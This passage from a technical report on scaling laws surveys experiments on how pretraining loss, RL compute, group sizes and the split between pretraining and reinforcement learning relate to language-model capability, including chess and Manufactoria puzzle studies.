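Loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few of them depend on any given skill. Suppose one token in a hundred requires arithmetic, and the probability the model gives to the right digit rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.022, a quarter of the drop from the hundredfold increase in compute. Small improvements also compound over long tasks. If a proof has fifty steps and the chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of a correct proof rises from 0.5% to 60%.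 Modest improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability to someone who tests only finished proofs.

Such changes are hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell, reversed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend. Some of this irregularity comes from the choice of experiment. For example, one reading test showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but it did show a trend in another set with a wider range of losses.

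*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more positive. It cites a finding that models trained on the same data have about the same capabilities if their losses are equal, whatever their size, architecture or tokenizer. The two results are compatible. Models with equal losses can score alike even if scores jump at a certain loss, but a researcher who has seen only models before the jump can't tell where it will come. Forecasts can still be fairly good on average. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), standard curves predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56 points. A neural network that used the losses on individual tokens and the earlier scores on each task had an average error of 1.99 points, which suggests that averaging the loss discards useful information.

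The condition about training data seriously limits what can be inferred about general capability from loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection seemed better for a question-answering test depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code. Loss is always measured on some particular text, and a lower value shows better prediction of text like that. Kaplan and colleagues did find that loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, improved in step with loss on the training distribution, but all of this was text that people had already written.

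General capability also includes carrying out long tasks that nobody has written up. When researchers measure loss, the model predicts each token of a human text from the correct tokens before it, whereas an agent repairing Astropy has to continue from its own earlier commands, including the mistaken ones. The controlled experiments do not cover tasks of that length, because they require training hundreds of models, and models small enough for that would fail nearly all such tasks. The Chinchilla formula can be used to calculate that 0.069 of avoidable loss remains after the hundredfold increase, but not whether that loss comes from obscure facts and turns of phrase or from the reasoning that a new scientific theory would require.

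## Experiments on the scale of reinforcement learning

Pretraining experiments measure prediction, but in RL every attempt at a task gets a score, so researchers can measure success directly. They plot the pass rate, the average share of a model's attempts that succeed, against the compute used for RL. The first large study of this kind was *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour).

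### One training step

Most runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already undergone SFT on worked reasoning. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems from a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong.

The advantage of an attempt is again its reward minus the group's average, so with four right attempts out of sixteen it is +1.5 for each right one and −0.5 for each wrong one. The training software then changes the weights in the direction

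Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and π(yᵢₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t of that attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more probable. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all sixteen attempts begin with the same sentence, the four advantages of +1.5 and twelve of −0.5 cancel out, and the update has no net effect on that sentence. The probabilities change only where right attempts differ from wrong ones. The differences that mattered can't be identified from a single group, so a phrase that happens to occur only in the right attempts is reinforced as much as the decisive step, and such coincidences average out only over many groups.

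A group in which all sixteen attempts succeed teaches the model nothing, just like one in which all sixteen fail, because every advantage is zero. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes both a success and a failure is almost 100% for p = 0.5, but only 15% for p = 0.01 and 1.6% for p = 0.001. It is also 15% for p = 0.99, so a problem that has become too easy wastes as much compute as one that is still too hard. Khatri and colleagues left groups out of the update if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and they stopped using a problem once the model solved it in 90% of attempts.

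The attempts also come from a slightly outdated version of the model. In a typical run, 64 chips generated attempts while 16 others updated the model's weights. The software corrects for this by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was generated. Errors in this ratio mattered a great deal.

### The sigmoid law

For a fixed model and set of problems, Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate R after compute C by an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

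R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The following example uses the invented values R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.70, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Added by the last tenfold increase |
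|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.336 | |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.164 |
| 10,000 | 0.664 | 0.164 |
| 100,000 | 0.696 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.700 | 0.004 |

Around the midpoint, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the pass rate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of chess, therefore fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute before the curve levels off. The real curves were mostly steeper than the example, with B close to 2. With B = 2, the pass rate in the example would rise from 0.304 at 100 GPU-hours to 0.696 at 10,000, and the next tenfold increase would add only 0.004.

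The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early public example of large-scale RL, had used the same number of GPU-hours on older chips, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first half of their run, excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early progress follows a different pattern. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the predicted curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0.

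This forecast was easier than it sounds. The fitted constants, C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, imply that the run had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The second half can therefore have added at most 0.03 to the pass rate, compared with an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling. A forecast made before the midpoint would have been a much harder test. The run's continued improvement is still informative, because one established recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

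### What moves the ceiling

Close to the ceiling, each tenfold increase in compute divides the remaining gap by about 10^B, which is 50 for the longest run. By the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute removes only about a third of the avoidable loss. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, but one reason for the contrast is that a pretraining run keeps receiving new text, whereas these RL runs went through the same problems again and again. Once a run has nearly exhausted its problems, further progress depends on raising the ceiling. Several changes did this:

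| Change | Fitted ceiling before | Fitted ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 attempts per step instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.610 | 0.710 |

Numerical precision matters because the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them run different software. Rounding makes the two sets of chips assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the correction for out-of-date attempts. Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers on both sets of chips removes much of this error.

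The loss type, the formula that turns advantages into updates, also affected the ceiling. Suppose a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated it and has 0.13 now, a ratio of 1.3. DAPO, an older formula, with a limit of 1.26, stops raising the token's probability. CISPO, a newer one, limits the token's weight but keeps raising its probability. CISPO and GSPO, another alternative, both reached considerably higher ceilings than DAPO.

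Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how to average over tokens, how to scale the advantages, whether to penalize long answers, and whether the generating chips receive new weights immediately or at the next round.

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time. Most of these variants reached the same ceiling within the error margin. Even going back to DAPO or to lower precision mostly just slowed the 8-billion-parameter model's training, although lower precision did hurt Llama-4 Scout. How much an ingredient contributes depends on which others are already present, just as the contributions of pretraining and RL depend on each other. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 was measured on one unfinished recipe, so a developer with a better loss formula might gain nothing from the same change.

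Early results can also lead to the wrong choice. The fitted constants imply that after 5,000 GPU-hours, the run with 14,000-token attempts had made 79% of its eventual gain, while the run with 32,000-token attempts, which had the higher ceiling, had made 18%. A laboratory choosing between them on a small budget would probably have picked the shorter attempts.

### Larger models and repeated problems

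The gain from Llama-4 Scout suggests that RL works better on a stronger starting model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this more systematically on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the failure rate L on 500 held-out ones. For a model with N parameters, they found

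log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N).

E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) measures how efficiently the model learns. k(N) grows with model size towards a limit K, reaching half of that limit at N₀ parameters. For the base models, one fit gave K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. With these values, ten times the RL compute cuts the failure rate by 1% for the smallest model, 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 20% at 32 billion and 23% at 72 billion. The reduction would not exceed 27% however large the model. A law fitted to the models up to 32 billion parameters predicted the learning efficiency of the largest one well, and the same form fitted four Llama models.

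At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the largest model, which had 72 billion parameters, because each training step required less compute and it could train for more steps.

This power law has no ceiling, so if it held indefinitely, the largest model would halve its failures with about 430 times the compute and eventually solve everything. The same kind of law wrongly predicted a ceiling of 1.0 for the 100,000-hour run, so it probably describes only the middle of an S-shaped curve. Tan and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped formula with a floor on the failure rate, and it matched their data well too. A close fit over the measured range therefore isn't enough to choose between the two formulas, although they predict very different results from a hundred times more compute.

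Repeating problems in RL does less harm than repeating text in pretraining. With the total amount of training held constant, using each problem up to 25 times gave about the same result as using fresh problems, and overfitting became clear only at 100 repetitions. This is likely because the model writes new attempts each time, so it learns from different text. By contrast, Chai and Xiong found that the average value of repeated pretraining text fell to half that of fresh text within about ten epochs.

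### Dividing a budget of attempts

A developer also has to decide how to spend a given number of attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide the budget into three factors:

C = B_p × n × M,

where B_p is the number of problems per step, n the number of attempts at each problem, and M the number of steps. With 32 problems per step, a million attempts pay for about 2,000 steps with groups of sixteen, or about 250 steps with groups of 128.

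In experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best group size (the number of attempts per problem) grew with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the main model initially solved 30 to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512 attempts, although the experiments went up to 2,048. The number of problems per step mattered much less. Khatri and colleagues had found that group size made little difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem and kept the total number of attempts per step fixed.

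Larger groups give a less noisy average and are more likely to include a rare success. When each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures rises from 1.6% with 16 attempts to 40% with 512. On hard problems, larger groups mainly helped the model solve problems it had previously failed, while on easy problems they mainly made it more reliable, so that it succeeded in all four attempts instead of only some.

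For the average pass rate, the best group size was smaller on hard problems than on easier ones. With very large groups, most attempts go to problems that stay unsolved. Smaller groups allow more updates on problems the model already solves occasionally.

If there were only one problem to learn, theory would favour more steps over larger groups. Cheng and colleagues attribute the opposite result to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. The model ended up almost never solving some problems that it had initially solved 30 to 60% of the time. Larger groups spread progress more evenly across problems. In another experiment, training only on problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts made it much worse at easier ones, and mixing in easier problems prevented most of the damage. Interference is also a risk when a developer trains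 one model on thousands of different tasks, but the best group size on a single set of mathematics problems gives little idea of how strong it would be.

### Games without pretraining

All these experiments started from pretrained models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) instead trained small networks from random weights on two video games with randomly generated levels. Starpilot is a space shooter, and in Craftax the player explores, fights and descends into dungeons. An untrained network occasionally scores points in both, so RL has rewards to learn from at the start.

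The average game score was a poor basis for forecasts, because designers choose how many points each achievement earns, and a small gain in skill can raise the score a lot or not at all. The researchers at Google DeepMind therefore used a version of Elo, the rating system used in competitive chess. They had all the trained networks play the same 1,024 levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the results. A 400-point advantage in rating corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning.

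The best rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so a network trained with ten times the compute of another would beat it on about 80% of levels. The researchers fitted these lines to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and tested them on larger runs.

| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
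| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At a hundred times the largest fitted budget, both forecasts were about 80 points too high, an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. The 100,000-hour run extrapolated much less far, only twofold. But in Craftax, the last tenfold increase in budget added only about 100 points instead of the predicted 224, which could be the start of a plateau. The Craftax run still scored 54.0% on the game's own scale, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published result. It used 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier run used 4 billion.

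The smooth overall trend also had an exception. In Craftax, a larger network outperformed a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, did worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and outperformed it again at 10¹⁵. This is probably because the networks first learned to fight, then stopped fighting when they discovered that entering the dungeon earned more reward. Since they were replacing one skill with another instead of adding to what they knew, extra capacity didn't help at that point, and the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not hold for every environment, because the way rewards are arranged in a particular game can change the order in which skills appear and disappear.

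### From fixed problems to general capability

Elo ratings can't be used to compare unrelated tasks, because they show only how networks rank against each other at one game. Pass rates are easier to interpret, but they depend on the difficulty of the chosen problems. A ceiling of 0.645 on one set of mathematics problems doesn't imply that the model would fail on 35.5% of any other set. Tan and colleagues make the same point about their constants.

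Khatri and colleagues took a small step towards breadth by training one model on mathematics and code together. Both pass rates followed predictable curves. The ceiling for mathematics was 0.595, compared with 0.610 when the model was trained on mathematics alone. The difference was within the margin of error, so there was no clear sign of interference between the two subjects. Forecasts from such curves may be less dependable elsewhere. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the curves' accuracy varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

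A model can improve steadily on held-out problems from its training set without improving on other tests. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their held-out pass rate was still rising. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved results on four other mathematics tests, from school problems to competition questions. Scores in programming and graduate-level science hardly changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

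No public law relates RL compute to general capability. All the laws for language models in these studies describe what happens when a developer uses more compute to train a model on a fixed set of problems. General capability depends on what happens when the developer adds new kinds of problem, and none of the formulas has a term for the variety of problems. Khatri and colleagues leave laws covering pretraining compute, model size and the amount of RL data to future work, along with laws for agents. The longest attempts in their experiments had about 32,000 tokens, while those in Xiaomi's training run averaged 110,000 to 150,000 and used tools repeatedly.

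## Experiments that divide one budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer using both methods on one budget has to decide how much RL to give up for a better base model. The scaling laws for RL can't be used to choose this split because they treat the base model as fixed, and the Chinchilla law predicts only pretraining loss. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 chess study by Jingyan Shen and colleagues, varies pretraining and RL compute in the same models and fits a single law to the results.

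### A complete training pipeline for chess

Chess models are small and every move can be checked, so dozens of complete training runs are practical. Shen and colleagues trained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 52 billion tokens. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in games that people played on the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as check.

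SFT then taught the models to reason in moves, without any English. For each puzzle, a pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue, and software wrote these out one after another. The model being trained learned to produce such a list and then play the best line in it. In RL, the models attempted puzzles with one best move at every turn, and earned a reward of 1 only if they found every one of those moves.

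Shen and colleagues ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each pretrained for various lengths of time, which gave 36 combinations. Each token of an attempt took 10 FLOP per parameter: two to generate it, two to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and six to train on it. For each total compute budget, they looked for the checkpoint that gave the best result after the remaining compute went into RL. When the budget was small, putting nearly all of it into pretraining worked best. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

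That holds for pass@1, but on pass@16 the larger models gained almost nothing from RL and sometimes got slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of the budget.

### The joint law

The law fitted to these runs is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the compute used for RL. C_ref is fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the expected pass rate when C_RL equals C_ref. The second term adjusts for using more or less RL compute than that, and g is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

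Pretraining therefore affects both f and g. A lower loss raises f, and the ranking of models by loss closely matched their ranking after RL. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. More RL did not even out the differences between base models. More pretraining tokens also raised g, so RL improved the model faster (correlation 0.84), while the number of parameters mattered less. The runs for the smallest model were long enough to estimate a ceiling too, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 depending on the pretraining.

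For runs left out of the fit, the law's predicted pass rates had a typical error of 0.019. When the fit excluded all runs of the largest model, the error for that model was 0.048, which is a fairer guide to how well the law extends to larger models.

Suppose a developer has 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train a model with 200 million parameters, ignoring the compute used for SFT. In the table, the assumed loss after 40 billion tokens is 0.480, of which 0.015 is due to limited data, and the assumed g is 0.050. The differences between the columns follow from the fitted values: f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L), a data exponent of 0.679 in the loss law, and a g that rises by about 0.017 with each tenfold increase in tokens.

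| | 20% for RL | 80% for RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 40 billion | 10 billion |
| RL compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pretraining loss | 0.480 | 0.503 |
| Pass rate at the reference compute, f | 0.303 | 0.233 |
| Gain per tenfold increase in RL, g | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Correction for actual RL compute | −0.046 | −0.013 |
| Predicted pass rate | 0.257 | 0.220 |

Four times as much RL doesn't make up for only a quarter as much pretraining here. An even split would give 0.260, slightly better than either column, so the exact share matters little over a wide range. Shen and colleagues also calculated that results change little around the best split.

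The best share for RL rises with the budget because each doubling of pretraining tokens reduces loss by less than the one before, while under this law each doubling of RL compute adds as much as the last. Shen and colleagues used the law to score thousands of hypothetical recipes. The best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where a model with 50 million parameters first became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a model with 680 million did.

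### Why the law stops short of frontier budgets

Because the fit is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, it eventually predicts pass rates above 100%. For a chess model with as many active parameters as MiMo-V2.6-Pro (42 billion) and as many training tokens (27 trillion), g would reach about 0.12 if it kept rising at the fitted rates. With a loss close to the lowest possible, f would be about 0.68. The predicted pass rate would then exceed 100% at about 4 × 10²² FLOP of RL, roughly the compute used in forty of Xiaomi's training steps.

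The line fits only the middle of Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid. The curve had already begun to flatten on the easiest puzzles, where the 200- and 680-million-parameter models improved slowly under RL (low g) because they had few puzzles left to solve. The rule that more pretraining speeds up RL broke down there. So the rising share for RL at small budgets doesn't show whether a large developer should increase its own share further.

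Theory gives some reason to doubt that RL's best share always grows with the budget. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, worked out the best division between SFT and RL for a highly simplified learner that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision separately, while RL gives a reward only if the whole series is right. With six decisions and a 50% chance of getting each right, the learner earns the reward in 1.6% of attempts; at 80%, it does so in 26%. RL therefore starts slowly and benefits from some SFT first. In this model, the best share for RL can rise or fall as the budget grows, and it is larger when the SFT labels contain more errors.

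### What RL did to individual moves

A chess position has few enough legal moves that researchers can track how RL changes the probability of each one. Shen and colleagues sampled 128 reasoning traces per position from a 50-million-parameter model to estimate these probabilities before and during RL.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong favourite while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. RL eventually made the right move the most likely, though a different wrong move kept substantial probability.

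This mixture can explain why pass@1 rises while pass@16 doesn't. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two puzzles on a single attempt. Pass@1 is then 5% and pass@16 is 56%. If RL raises one probability to 60% and lowers the other to zero, average pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@16 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second puzzle in any number of attempts.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL had only made the model more confident in its existing preferences. They raised all the old probabilities to a common power, which accounted for only about 17% of the change after 750 steps. The models' reasoning also improved, mostly in breadth. They considered more and better alternatives but did not look further ahead, and they seldom found a long solution in full.

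### Language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters

Chess has 81 tokens, exact checking and no need for general knowledge, so the percentages can't be carried over to language. To test whether the general pattern holds there, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They put each checkpoint through the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and g rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The experiment used only one model size and didn't search for the best split, so it supports the form of the law but provides no evidence about what share of the budget each stage should get.

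In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) showed that RL can work early in pretraining. They applied it to early checkpoints of another 1-billion-parameter model, and after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining it raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from about 2% to 18%. Some early runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. The result does not contradict the advice to pretrain first, because they ran RL until the model stopped improving, however much compute that took, and so did not show that early RL is the best use of the compute.

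The two studies agree fairly well on what makes RL effective. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher on harder problems before RL but gained no more from it than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from RL. Bansal and colleagues also found that RL raised pass@32 when they skipped SFT and lowered it when SFT came first. Pass@16 may therefore have stayed flat in chess partly because SFT always came first there.

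The choice of text mattered even more in *EvoLM*, for which Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They pretrained on general web text, continued on mathematical text (a form of mid-training), and finished with SFT and RL. For the 1-billion-parameter model, general pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens improved results little, whether measured before or after RL, while mathematical text helped much more. Without mathematical text, RL could leave the model with a lower pass@16 than SFT alone. The benefit of RL tended to grow with the amount of mathematical text, though results levelled off after about 32 billion tokens.

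This seems to conflict with the chess study, in which longer pretraining kept helping. The results probably differ because every chess game is relevant to chess puzzles, while most web pages have little to do with mathematics.

RL also reached diminishing returns, at four to eight passes over 100,000 problems, and pass@16 fell after the fourth pass. Qi and colleagues then divided a fixed 100,000 problems between SFT and RL. Mathematics scores were best with at least 70,000 problems for SFT, while scores on other subjects, such as logic and reading tables, were best with 90,000 for RL. The best split therefore depends on whether the developer wants a specialist or a more general model, and a law fitted only to chess puzzles can't account for that difference.

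Qi and colleagues also found that a checkpoint taken after 40 billion tokens of a longer run did worse than a model whose whole training schedule was planned for 40 billion. On the easiest problems in one mathematics test, the checkpoint's pass@16 was 9% and the other model's was 18%. Bansal and colleagues used checkpoints from longer runs, so they may have underestimated what early RL can do.

### Reasoning data and RL during pretraining

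The boundary between the two budgets is partly conventional, since developers can move material from later stages into pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, mathematics and code, while worked questions and answers made up a fifth of another's training mix. After the same SFT and RL, the first averaged 37.9% on eight tests and the second 56.7%. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the first scored 12.3% and the second 45.2%.

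Akter and colleagues say that the gap grew at every stage of training, but their tables don't show it growing during RL. From the end of SFT to the end of RL, the gap fell from 22 points to 19 in mathematics and from 25 to 19 in code, and stayed at about 18 in science. RL added little to either model, so the experiment shows that a short round of RL failed to make up for weaker pretraining, but not that better pretraining increases the gain from RL. It also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the second model saw far more worked solutions in total, some of them from the same collection used in SFT.

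Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned next-token prediction into an RL task, which they call reinforcement pre-training. The model reads the beginning of a text, reasons about what comes next, makes a prediction, and gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text. In principle, this makes any document a set of checkable problems. On the hardest tokens of some competition mathematics, reinforcement pre-training reached 23.8% accuracy, compared with 20.4% for ordinary prediction.

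This training started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason through distillation, so despite the name it was not pretraining from scratch. It used only 4,428 problems and their solutions. On a separate set of 200 questions, the trained model scored 56.3% and the original model 51.2%. Further RL raised these scores by 2.0 and 1.5 points respectively, a difference of one question.

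The method also takes a lot of compute. If the model makes eight attempts of 1,000 tokens each at predicting one token, generating and training on them takes about 10,000 times the compute of ordinary pretraining on that token. Dong and colleagues reduced the compute needed by training only on tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related method for the last phase of pretraining. The model still generates reasoning before each prediction, but the reward is denser and no separate checker is needed. This method raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on eight mathematics and science tests by 19%.

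The evidence that improving either pretraining or RL increases the gains from the other comes from chess models with up to 680 million parameters and language models with about 1 billion. Nearly all of it concerns chess puzzles or mathematics. In models with 8 billion parameters, pretraining still greatly affected performance after RL, but better pretraining did not visibly increase the gains from RL. Pretraining each of these models took only about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to pretrain MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

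## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

If RL only makes a model do reliably what its base model already did occasionally, pretraining limits what RL can achieve. Once those occasional successes had become reliable, further gains would require a better base model or a better teacher. If RL can add abilities, a developer could keep extending a model by training it on new tasks. In the chess study, RL did both. It mostly raised the probability of moves the base model already favoured, but sometimes found one the base model had almost never played. For language models, researchers usually test this by giving the model hundreds of attempts at each problem before and after RL and comparing how many problems it solves at least once.

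### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images, mostly using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version did when each had 128 attempts per problem.

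For a problem that a model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 2% of the time and the second 1% of the time, while the RL model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. The table gives each model's average pass@k over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 30% |
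| 16 | 21% | 50% |
| 48 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The RL model is twenty times better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem, and the base model overtakes it at the 48th attempt.

The real losses were much smaller than in this example. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
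|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on both sets and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. After that, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the other set, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. By step 450 the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, so part of the later drop in pass@256 looks like overfitting.

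The two models also solved largely the same problems. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved one that the base model missed and missed four that the base model solved. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL model's solutions, and found that they resembled the solutions the base model was already most likely to write. They checked this on only two problems.

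According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems that a model can no longer solve after RLVR are those the base model rarely answered correctly. On such problems, training can settle on a wrong approach before it has ever rewarded the right one.

Even if RL can only bring out abilities the base model already has, it still has much room to improve. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and on the 821 test problems, the pass@1 of every RL-trained model was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

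### A puzzle the base model never solved

A fair test of whether RL can add abilities needs problems that the base model always fails. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built some from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for it that no model could have seen in pretraining. One kind of instruction removes the front piece of tape and routes the robot by that piece's colour, and another adds a piece at the end. In the main set of puzzles, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

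Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0% at pass@128 on the 100 test puzzles. Ordinary RL got nowhere, because a program earned a reward only if it passed every test case, and none did. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. It stopped improving after about 100 steps, with fully correct programs still making up less than 1% of attempts.
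2. The reward became all-or-nothing again. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, a term for abrupt learning after a long plateau.

The final model solved the whole test set. The first stage could be useful even if few of its programs were correct, because each step used 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, 450 steps would yield about 350 correct programs for the second reward to reinforce.

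The base model's 12,800 failed attempts don't prove that it could never succeed, because they don't rule out a success rate of one in 5,000. A defender of the sharpening view could argue that RL only amplified a very rare success, but RL would have had to increase the success rate several thousandfold, and only after partial credit had made learning possible.

Practice on easier puzzles could replace the first stage if they were closely related to the target puzzles. After some basic exercises, one version of the model practised matching repeated colour patterns and another practised reading the colours as binary numbers. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally hard, but only the first prepared the model for the target puzzles. Partial credit also failed on a harder set, where the share of test cases passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

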